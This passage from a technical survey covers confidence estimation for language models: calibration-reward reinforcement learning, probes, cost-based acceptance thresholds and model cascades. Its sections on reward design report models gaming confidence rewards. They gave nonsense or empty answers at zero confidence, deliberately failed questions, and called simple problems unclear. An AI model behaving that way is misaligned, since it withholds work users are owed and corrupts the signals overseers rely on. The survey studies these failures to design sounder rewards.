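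Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a contrary result for broader patterns of behaviour. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a right answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates in different situations. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.24 with its measured behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 for its predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves.

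Unlike the models in *Looking Inward*, most of these models weren't trained to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some predictions but didn't transfer broadly, and it changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute a single response internally, but that no single computation represents how often it does something across many situations.

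Seeing a model's activations doesn't necessarily help others predict its behaviour either. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with three tools that translate activations into descriptions or labelled features than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

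Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much of the variation in each kind of behaviour is specific to the individual model. In tests of how agents handle a policy, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was model-specific. For accuracy across exam subjects, the share was about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Models can differ more on individual questions than on whole subjects, but a model still has much less to gain from self-knowledge when judging its correctness than when predicting its behaviour.

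## Reinforcement learning that rewards the answer and the confidence together

Most of the judges described so far learned from a stored collection of graded answers. A reasoning model can write out its reasoning, give an answer and state its confidence as a number, all in one response. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answer and the confidence together. A program already has to check each answer to compute the reward, so the correctness labels require no extra work.

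The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so nothing discourages the overconfidence that this training also produces in label probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term for the stated confidence and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

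c − (q − c)²

At 80% confidence, the reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

An RLCR response contains the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and the confidence. Training uses a version of GRPO. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and training makes responses that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely. Every word in a response gets the same reward. The responses always come from the current model, so its confidence training reflects its current ability. LM-TOAST, by contrast, learned from the answers of two weaker models.

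### Why the combined reward favours better answers

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability, and the expected reward is then p². Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.36. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

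Without the first c in the reward, the expected value is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². At the best confidence, q = p, this is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0 for p = 0 or p = 1. On a hard question, where a model often can't be certain of giving the right answer, it can easily get the perfect score of 0 by giving a nonsense answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

The same problem returns if the confidence term has too much weight. With a weight of k, the best expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 2 and p = 0.3, that is −0.12, so a real attempt earns less than a nonsense answer, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that k must be at most 1.

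Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic loss is unsafe at any weight because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues tested this in a guessing game with five options, where the model could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic loss, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the squared error, it made valid guesses and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 2%. The logarithmic version didn't collapse this way on ordinary questions, but Tan and colleagues found models deliberately failing some questions in practical datasets.

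The reward can also be understood in terms of selective prediction, where a user accepts only answers with confidence above a threshold t. Suppose the user gains 1 − t from each accepted right answer and loses t from each accepted wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives RLCR's reward. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the user's threshold during training.

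### RLCR against correctness-only training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of question. The first came from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so many were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The second kind was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

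The table compares RLCR with three ways to get confidence from a model trained only for correctness: asking it for a number, averaging the probabilities of the words in its answer, and training a second 7B model as a judge. All figures are percentages. "Other data" is the average over six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training data | Confidence from | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other data | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
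|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Stated number | 63.0 | 50 | 37 | 53.9 | 50 | 46 |
| HotpotQA | Answer probability | 63.0 | 72 | 36 | 53.9 | 60 | 42 |
| HotpotQA | Separate judge | 63.0 | 66 | 7 | 53.9 | 58 | 24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 69 | 3 | 56.2 | 68 | 21 |
| Mathematics | Stated number | 72.9 | 47 | 26 | 52.5 | 52 | 49 |
| Mathematics | Answer probability | 72.9 | 52 | 26 | 52.5 | 52 | 43 |
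| Mathematics | Separate judge | 72.9 | 78 | 10 | 52.5 | 55 | 33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 67 | 10 | 50.9 | 60 | 25 |
| Mathematics | RLCR with warm-up | 72.2 | 78 | 8 | 43.8 | 66 | 18 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than one point on the training task. It did less well at ranking answers. The separate judge ranked mathematics answers much better than plain RLCR did, and on HotpotQA the answer probability had the highest AUROC, although it would need recalibration. RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar data, where it ranked answers better than all three alternatives, though its calibration error there was still above 20%.

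Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from writing an analysis. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 3% to 9% and its responses became less than half as long. When they asked the model trained only on the correctness reward to write an analysis, its ECE fell only slightly, from 37% to 34%.

The warm-up was a short round of supervised training on 500 analyses written by a stronger model. It improved confidence but lowered accuracy on other data to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one instruction to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training.

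### Confidence that stays near its starting values

The proof describes the best possible model, but training may not reach it. Wang, Luo and colleagues asked three models for their confidence on mathematics problems before any such training (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong.

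Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence numbers that the model writes. If the model almost always writes 0.95, it rarely writes 0.3, so training rarely rewards 0.3 even when it would score better. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise, because the model only moved between a few high values. In Damani and colleagues' own test of Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the ECE was 23% with RLCR and 36% without it, a much smaller improvement than with Qwen2.5-7B. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a lightly tuned run on Qwen3-14B in which average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy was between 69% and 81%.

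Wang and colleagues solve this with supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each one a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only in right responses. Starting from this model improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, including RLCR. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses an output that the calibration loss can adjust directly, instead of training confidence as written text.

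### Rewarding confidence after accuracy

Damani and colleagues observed the failure that the derivation predicts. When they took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with a reward for confidence alone, its accuracy and ECE both fell to 0% because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw the same behaviour in a model that states its confidence before it answers. They trained it first for accuracy and then only for confidence. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked which x makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and requested more context, although the answer is simply −2. On a simple trigonometry problem, it stated a confidence of 0.005 and called the instruction unclear.

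Their reward compares confidence with the share of right answers in a group of G responses, so the expected penalty for an accurate confidence is p(1 − p) ÷ G. This is smaller than the p(1 − p) in the derivation but still lowest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Sequential training also lowered T5's accuracy, but through forgetting, whereas here the reward can be higher for worse answers.

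One remedy is to apply the confidence reward only to the words that express confidence. When Damani and colleagues limited it to the analysis and the confidence score, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The ECE was 8%, but the AUROC was only 53%, so the scores still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Separate rewards within one response

Li and colleagues' method, CoCA, trains the model to answer and to state its confidence from the start, but rewards the two separately. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each with a confidence followed by an answer. The answer's reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence's reward is minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the share of right answers in the group. The algorithm compares each reward with its group average and applies the result only to the words of the corresponding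 segment, so the model isn't directly rewarded for writing worse answers that make its stated confidence more accurate.

The table compares CoCA with other ways to predict success before Qwen2.5-7B answers. All figures are percentages. The first three methods use a model trained only for correctness, and the separate judge is a 1.5B model that reads the question. The last three methods trained their confidence scores only on mathematics.

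| Confidence from | AUROC, maths | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts | ECE, maths | ECE, code | ECE, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 63 | 55 | 60 | 46 | 23 | 58 |
| Separate judge | 83 | 55 | 61 | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| Probe | 84 | 62 | 64 | 12 | 71 | 21 |
| CoCA | 71 | 72 | 69 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

As with RLCR, the separate methods ranked mathematics questions better than CoCA did, but CoCA's ranking transferred better to code and factual questions. CoCA also gives its confidence after about 10 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 840 for RLCR on mathematics, so a system could send a question elsewhere before generating an answer. RLCR ranked the mathematics answers better, with an AUROC of 85% against CoCA's 73% in that comparison, as might be expected because its score comes after the answer.

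Across three model sizes, CoCA was slightly less accurate on mathematics questions than the correctness-only model, by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points. Applying both rewards to the whole response, instead of separating them, raised mathematics accuracy from 49.9% to 52.8% but lowered the AUROC on code from 74% to 52%.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduced DCPO, in which the model states its confidence after the answer and each reward applies only to the words it scores. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, separating the rewards raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.8% and lowered its ECE from 25.8% to 12.8%.

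They attribute the difference to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If responses with higher confidence are more often right, a training step that makes right responses more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, the calibration reward pushes it down. This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, because the best model may have both high accuracy and good calibration even if the two rewards conflict during training.

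### Confidence before and after the answer

CoCA and RLCR use different targets for confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) argues that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. Suppose the model writes eight responses to one question and six are right. Before it starts reasoning, nothing distinguishes the eight responses, so the target for all of them is 0.75. Once it has written an answer, its confidence should reflect whether that answer is right, so the target is 1 for the six right responses and 0 for the other two.

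Using the wrong target should do more harm when the model states its confidence after the answer than when it does so before. Before the answer, individual correctness averages out to the success rate, as in the training for P(IK), so using it as the target only adds noise. After the answer, if every answer to a question has the same target of 75%, the model learns to ignore what it has just written.

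CALIBER trains the model to give both confidence numbers, each with its own target. It adds the two confidence rewards to the rewards for a right answer and a valid format. When training began with all the rewards together, the first number settled on a few values, because its reward varied little between responses to the same question and the other rewards outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues therefore begin with a stage that rewards only the first number and the format. Accuracy didn't collapse in the finished models, even though this stage took up 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps. This suggests that confidence-only training, though risky, doesn't always lead to refusals.

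On math problems like those in training, the second number from a 7B model had an ECE of 2.8% and an AUROC of 80.6%, compared with 9.2% and 75.3% for RLCR. The two methods were almost equal with a 30B model. A simplified version of CoCA at that size had a similarly low ECE, 2.3%, but an AUROC of only 51%.

These results may make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose the best version of each model. Their tests on other data avoid this bias. On trivia questions, the 7B model's ECE was 8.2% with CALIBER and 16.1% with RLCR.

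Swapping the two targets tests the argument more directly. Swapping raised ECE on three other datasets at both model sizes. On trivia, for example, the 30B model's ECE rose from 11% to 26%. But on the mathematics problems, swapping hardly changed the 7B model's results. Another method in the comparison, which used the group's success rate as the target after the answer, ranked the 7B model's mathematics answers better than RLCR did. The group's success rate is a steadier target, which may sometimes make up for the information it leaves out.

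### A separate calibrator trained on the same responses

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal), that trains answering and confidence prediction separately. CoCal trains the language model with the ordinary correctness reward and saves the activations and grade of each response the model writes during training. A small probe with four hidden layers learns to predict the grade from the activations. Because the probe is a separate network, training it can't affect the model's answers. The probe's input combines the last layer's activations at the final token with their average over the response.

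The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps, with eight responses to each of 256 questions per step, for a total of 245,760 responses. The probe learned from these responses in the order the model wrote them. In the version shown below, the target is the question's success rate for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives averages, in percent, over five sets of competition mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions. All the training used mathematics.

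| Method | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | ECE, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9 | 85.7 | 10.5 | 31.2 | 66.6 | 35.4 |
| DCPO | 58.8 | 83.1 | 13.9 | 31.6 | 62.4 | 48.3 |
| P(True), untrained | 63.8 | 85.9 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 69.4 | 53.1 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 63.8 | 90.4 | 12.9 | 31.1 | 73.9 | 32.2 |
| Probe trained afterwards | 63.8 | 87.6 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 65.1 | 17.6 |
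| CoCal | 63.8 | 88.4 | 10.3 | 31.1 | 72.5 | 10.4 |

CoCal did not lose mathematics accuracy as RLCR did, and its confidence transferred much better to factual questions than RLCR's. P(True), which uses no confidence training, ranked answers at least as well as RLCR but was badly calibrated. Agreement between samples ranked answers best but requires ten responses per question.

The probe trained afterwards had the same design and number of training responses, but they all came from the finished model. CoCal's data contained more mistakes because the model was weaker earlier in training. Answers from weaker models seemed a possible source of error in LM-TOAST, but here they may have helped by supplying a wider range of mistakes. CoCal also avoids 14 hours of extra sampling on one GPU, and the probe takes about 15 seconds to train.

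A version that used only the activations from before the answer had an AUROC of 78.5% on mathematics, about 10 points lower than the version that used the full response. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a probe that uses only those activations has to give every response to a question the same score. CoCal does not change the confidence the model states in words.

### The effect on the main task

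In these experiments, using one model for both the answer and the confidence usually lowers accuracy on the main task, mostly by less than one percentage point but sometimes by much more. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training on data similar to the training data. All values are percentages.

| Study | Model | Test | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 |
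| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B | Mathematics | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B | Mathematics | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 63.8 | 53.9 |

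Part of RLCR's accuracy loss on competition mathematics comes from the response format. Asking the model trained only for correctness to also state its confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4% in Ma, Wen and colleagues' tests, close to RLCR's 56.5%. In Ni and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 60.2%, still more than six points above RLCR.

The reward itself may explain some of the remaining loss in accuracy. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. At zero confidence the two earn the same, so training can't reinforce a rare success on a hard problem. On one of the competitions, Ni and colleagues found that over 99% of RLCR's confidence scores fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the range. No experiment has tested this explanation. The loss also depends on the model, since on the 2024 AIME problems RLCR trailed correctness-only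 training by 15 points with Qwen3-8B but by only 2 points with Qwen3-14B.

Training a model to answer and state its confidence together can raise or lower its accuracy on other data. RLCR training on HotpotQA raised that accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by 1.5 points for OLMo-2-7B. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Finlay and colleagues' 30B model scored 59.9% after correctness-only training, 42.8% after RLCR and 58.0% after CALIBER. A developer who trains both tasks in one model therefore needs to compare its accuracy with that of a correctness-only version on new kinds of question also. A developer with access to the model's activations can avoid the risk by using a separate probe.

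## Deciding which answers to accept or pass on

A system with a confidence score can accept an answer or pass the input to a larger model or a person. The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and how many resources the larger model or person would need.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a person's review costs R, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the classifier's answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Accepting is cheaper than review when

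(1 − p)E < R, which means p > 1 − R ÷ E

Chow's rule accepts an answer when its expected loss from error is lower than the loss from reviewing it. If an error has a loss of 20 and a review has a loss of 1, the system should accept answers whose probability of being correct, p, is above 0.95. An answer with p = 0.97 has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so the system should accept it. An answer with p = 0.90 has an expected loss of 2, so a person should review it. If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, passing an answer on has an expected loss of 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

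*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for language models that call software tools, where a wrong call might delete files. A right call scores 1, a wrong call scores −f, and doing nothing scores 0. Making the call has a higher expected score than doing nothing when p, the probability that the call is right, is above f ÷ (1 + f). The threshold is therefore 0.5 when f = 1 and 0.9 when f = 9.

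### Calibrated scores or a good ranking

The cost rule compares a probability with a fixed number, so it needs calibrated scores. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the system accepts them at an expected cost of 4 each, even though reviewing each would cost 1.

An underconfident judge sends too many answers to review. If a judge is trained on balanced data for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the correction formula converts a raw score of 0.68 to a true probability of 0.95, and a raw score of 0.95 to 0.994. A developer who set the threshold at a raw score of 0.95 would pay 1 to review some answers with an expected error cost of only 0.12.

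If a team can review only 100 of every 1,000 answers, it should review the 100 with the lowest scores. The scores only have to rank the answers well, because rescaling them without changing their order selects the same 100.

Calibration alone isn't enough for the cost rule. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.80 is calibrated, but no answer passes the 0.95 threshold, so people have to review everything.

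Subramani and colleagues found something similar with three Llama models. At thresholds above 0.5, acting on the raw probability of the tool call nearly always scored worse than never acting. Recalibrating the probability removed the losses, but at a threshold of 0.9 it scored about 0, the same as never acting. A random forest that also compared the final output with text decoded from the model's earlier layers scored higher at both thresholds, although the gain at 0.9 was not statistically significant for the smallest model. On one of the models, a random forest trained on 300 graded tool calls beat a recalibration method fitted on all 1,500.

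### Sending inputs to a larger model

A larger model makes mistakes too. If it would be right with probability q and costs C to run, passing the input on costs C + (1 − q)E. The system should keep the small model's answer when

(q − p)E < C

With E = 20, C = 1, p = 0.40 and q = 0.42, using the larger model reduces the expected loss from errors by 0.4 but costs 1. Sending the input on isn't worth it, even though the small model's answer is probably wrong.

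Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this kind of routing with pairs of models from three families, using the gap between the two highest label probabilities as the confidence score. On a topic classification task, the smaller Qwen3 model was right 75.3% of the time and the larger one 84.3%. Sending the larger model the half of the inputs on which the smaller one was least confident gave 83.2% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for sending a random half.

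On difficult exam questions, passing low-confidence answers to the larger model worked no better than passing on answers at random for two of the three model families. Both models were wrong on about two thirds of these questions, and the mistakes the larger model could correct were not concentrated among the small model's low-confidence answers.

Hossen and colleagues also found that using one threshold for all languages can pass on a larger share of inputs from some languages than from others. When they sent half of all inputs to the larger model, the share sent varied by as much as 30 percentage points across four languages. Giving each language the same quota removed this difference and hardly changed overall accuracy.

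Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula for the error rate of such a cascade:

cascade error = (1 − d) × small model's error + d × large model's error + Cov(passed on, large model wrong) − Cov(passed on, small model wrong)

Here d is the share of inputs passed on, and Cov is the covariance, which is zero if the system chooses inputs at random. Suppose the small model is wrong on 30% of inputs, the large one is wrong on 10%, and d is 40%. Random selection gives an error rate of 22%. Now suppose the system uses the score to pass on most of the inputs the small model gets wrong, and these make up 25% of all inputs. The covariance between an input being passed on and the small model being wrong is 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.13. If 7% of all inputs are passed on and the large model gets them wrong, the covariance for the large model is 0.07 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.03.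 The error rate is then 22% + 3% − 13% = 12%.

Zellinger and Thomson used P(True) to decide when to pass hard mathematics questions to a large model. If waiting time has no cost, using the large model for everything generally beat these cascades once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama3.1 405B, which remained the better choice in most settings with mistakes costing up to $10,000, even though Llama3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than the smaller Llama3.3 70B. They attribute this cascade's advantage to Llama3.1 405B's better P(True) scores. The test had only 250 questions, and Llama3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have favoured it slightly.

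A cascade can also give an input to a person without running the large model first. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small model do this in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*. On average across six benchmarks, abstentions rose by 4.1%, while running costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

### Self-REF: a confidence token after each answer

LM-TOAST's cascade combined two sizes of T5. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained larger models to mark their own answers for routing. Their method, Self-REF, has four steps:

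1. The small model answers the training questions.
2. A program adds a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. Both are new entries in the model's vocabulary.
3. The developer fine-tunes the small model on the marked answers with LoRA. The loss skips the words of the wrong answers, so the model learns to mark a mistake without learning to repeat it.
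4. In use, the model answers and the system computes the score P(confident) ÷ (P(confident) + P(unconfident)). If the score is below the threshold, the question goes to the larger model.

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the score is 0.75. Unlike P(True), this needs no second prompt.

Chuang and colleagues used Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B as small models and Llama3-70B, without fine-tuning, as the large one. The tasks were MMLU, elementary science (OpenBookQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table gives the percentage of questions that each system had to send to the large model to roughly match that model's accuracy.

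| Small model | Confidence score | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Answer probability, untrained | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Llama3-8B | Answer probability, fine-tuned | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Llama3-8B | Self-REF | 39 | 49 | 65 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | Answer probability, untrained | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Answer probability, fine-tuned | 95 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
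| Mistral-7B | Self-REF | 70 | 40 | 75 | 70 |

Two prompted scores (a stated number and a yes-or-no answer) required passing on 75% to 100% of questions. Self-REF has the lowest figure in every column, though its lead for Mistral on OpenBookQA is uncertain. The paper's text gives 50% there, which would tie with the fine-tuned answer probability, but the reported running time is more consistent with 40%.

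With Llama3-8B on MMLU, Self-REF matched the large model's accuracy of 73.9% and halved the time per token, from 0.292 to 0.145 seconds. The small model has to run on every question and, judging by the reported times, takes about 0.03 seconds per token, so a system that passes 90% of questions to the large model saves no time.

The share of answers passed on also depends on the small model's accuracy, so it doesn't measure ranking alone. The fine-tuned answer probability is the fairest comparison, because it also comes from a small model trained on the task.

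Chuang and colleagues conclude that better calibration does not guarantee better routing. With Mistral on MMLU, Self-REF had an ECE of 37%, compared with 17% for the fine-tuned answer probability, yet it passed on fewer questions. But their calibration figures are hard to interpret. For Llama on GSM8K, they report an ECE of 1.9% and a Brier score of 0.400. If they had calculated both from the same probability of being right, the Brier score could be at most about 0.27, so they probably used different quantities.

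Self-REF worked less well on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Llama had to send on 39% of MMLU questions after training on MMLU itself, and 70% after training on OpenBookQA. For Mistral, the share rose only from 70% to 75%.

### When a trained router may not be worth its cost

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared a trained router with the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, a score that needs no training. The router was a logistic regression that used only an embedding of the question to predict whether the small model would answer correctly. It was trained separately for each model on 1,000 graded questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The table gives AUROC in percent.

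| Model | MMLU-Pro, log-probability | MMLU-Pro, router | TriviaQA, log-probability | TriviaQA, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.4 | 66.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 66.2 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 56.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, the log-probability was clearly better than the router for Qwen and about equal to it for the other two models. On TriviaQA, the router was little better than guessing. Nguyen explains that the router had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question are easy, and this didn't carry over to trivia.

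Nguyen writes that the trained router never exceeds the log-probability, even with 1,000 examples. The learning curve for Llama contradicts this. The router's AUROC was 69.2% after 100 examples and 68.1% after 250, though results at these sizes varied a lot.

Even the better score adds little on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over the three models, the small model alone was right 35.8% of the time and the large one 78.7%. Sending the 40% of questions with the lowest log-probability to the large model raised accuracy to 55.8%. Sending a random 40% would have raised it to about 53%, so most of the improvement came from using the large model more often.

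Training the router took about two hours and cost about $25 per model. Nguyen considers the training justified only when the developer knows what questions to expect, the mix of questions is stable, and the system must choose a model before an answer exists. The router runs in less than a millisecond, whereas the log-probability requires a complete answer, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds to generate.

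These conditions apply to routers that see only the question, so a judge that sees the answer may still be worth training. The log-probability may also fail in some small models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that token-level entropy, a related measure of how spread out the word probabilities are, was uninformative in the small models it tested. The paper's alternative compares several sampled answers, but routing with it used more tokens than the baseline in all 35 combinations of dataset and model.

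### Automating answers at a fixed accuracy

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a trained score that does use the answer. They kept Gemma-2-2B fixed and added a linear probe with 2,305 weights, which reads the final layer's activations at the last token of the answer. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. They trained the probe on 74,873 automatically graded answers and set aside another 13,213 to decide when to stop training.

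The test set had 10,705 answers, of which 81% were right. Alves and Vermeersch measured how many answers each method could accept while keeping the average accuracy of the accepted answers at a target level. The last column uses six other question-answering datasets, on which Gemma was right only 65% of the time. All figures are percentages.

| Score | AUROC | Accepted at 95% accuracy | Accepted at 97% accuracy | Accepted at 95%, other datasets |
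|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 20.7 |
| Random forest on text embeddings | 80 | 22.7 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Answer probability | 80 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma prompted as a judge | 72 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Number stated with the answer | 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The probe's AUROC was only 8 points higher than that of the answer probability, but the probe could accept four times as many answers at 95% accuracy. Reaching a high accuracy target requires few mistakes among the highest-scoring answers, and the other methods had too many. With the probe, about 3% of all answers were wrong but accepted, and 43% of the answers sent to review were wrong.

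A group of answers can have an average accuracy of 95% even if some of them are less than 95% likely to be right. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, accepting such a group costs as much as reviewing all of it, and the answers with the lowest scores should have gone to review. At the 97% target, each accepted answer costs 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 on average. Per 1,000 answers, the probe's total cost is 382 × 0.6 + 618 × 1 = 847, compared with 966 for the answer probability and 1,000 for reviewing everything.

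The probe was badly calibrated at first, with an ECE of 22%, partly because its training gave less weight to right answers. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.6%. The stated number started with an ECE of 7% but could not be used for automation at any of the targets.

On the other datasets, the probe still ranked answers best, with an average AUROC of 82% against 73% for the answer probability. But its threshold did not transfer, since answers scoring above 0.5 were right 95% of the time on the original data and 88% on the new data. The last column of the table is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose each threshold using the same answers they then tested it on. All the tests used one small model and short factual answers.

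### Labels, computation, access and upkeep

The next table compares the practical requirements. The last row is the LoRA judge that Kapoor and colleagues trained.

| Method | Graded answers for training | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or label probability | None | Almost none | Output probabilities |
| Question-only router | 1,000 | Under 1 millisecond, before answering | Text |
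| Random forest on text embeddings | 74,873 | Embedding the passage, question and answer | Text |
| Linear probe | 74,873 | One small calculation, or up to one more pass | Activations |
| Self-REF | 3,395 to 10,000 | One token | Weights |
| LoRA judge | About 1,000 for most of the benefit | Reading the question and answer again | Weights |

A method may need fewer training answers than a study used. Other probes gave useful results with 160 to about 1,000 graded answers. These methods also need little computation. Alves and Vermeersch used 6 GPU-hours to generate all their data and less than two minutes to fit the probe, while Self-REF took between half an hour and four hours to train. If people have to grade the answers by hand, labelling is likely to cost far more than the computation.

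Every method, including the answer probability, needs some graded answers to set and check its threshold. If a closed model provides neither activations nor output probabilities, the developer has to use text alone.

When developers replace the model, they have to retrain a probe, because the new model's activations mean something different, and fine-tune again for Self-REF. The answer probability is available immediately, but they need to check its threshold. Nguyen's question-only router transferred fairly well between models. After training on Qwen's results, it predicted those of Llama and Mistral with an AUROC of 66% to 68%, because many of the same questions were hard for all three models.

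When the data change, reviewers' corrections supply new labels, but only for low-scoring answers. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people also review a sample of the high-confidence answers, to notice changes and collect data for retraining. If accepted answers are right about 95% of the time, an accuracy estimate from a random sample of 500 has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the penalty for a mistake is 20, each percentage point of accuracy changes the expected penalty by 0.2 per accepted answer.
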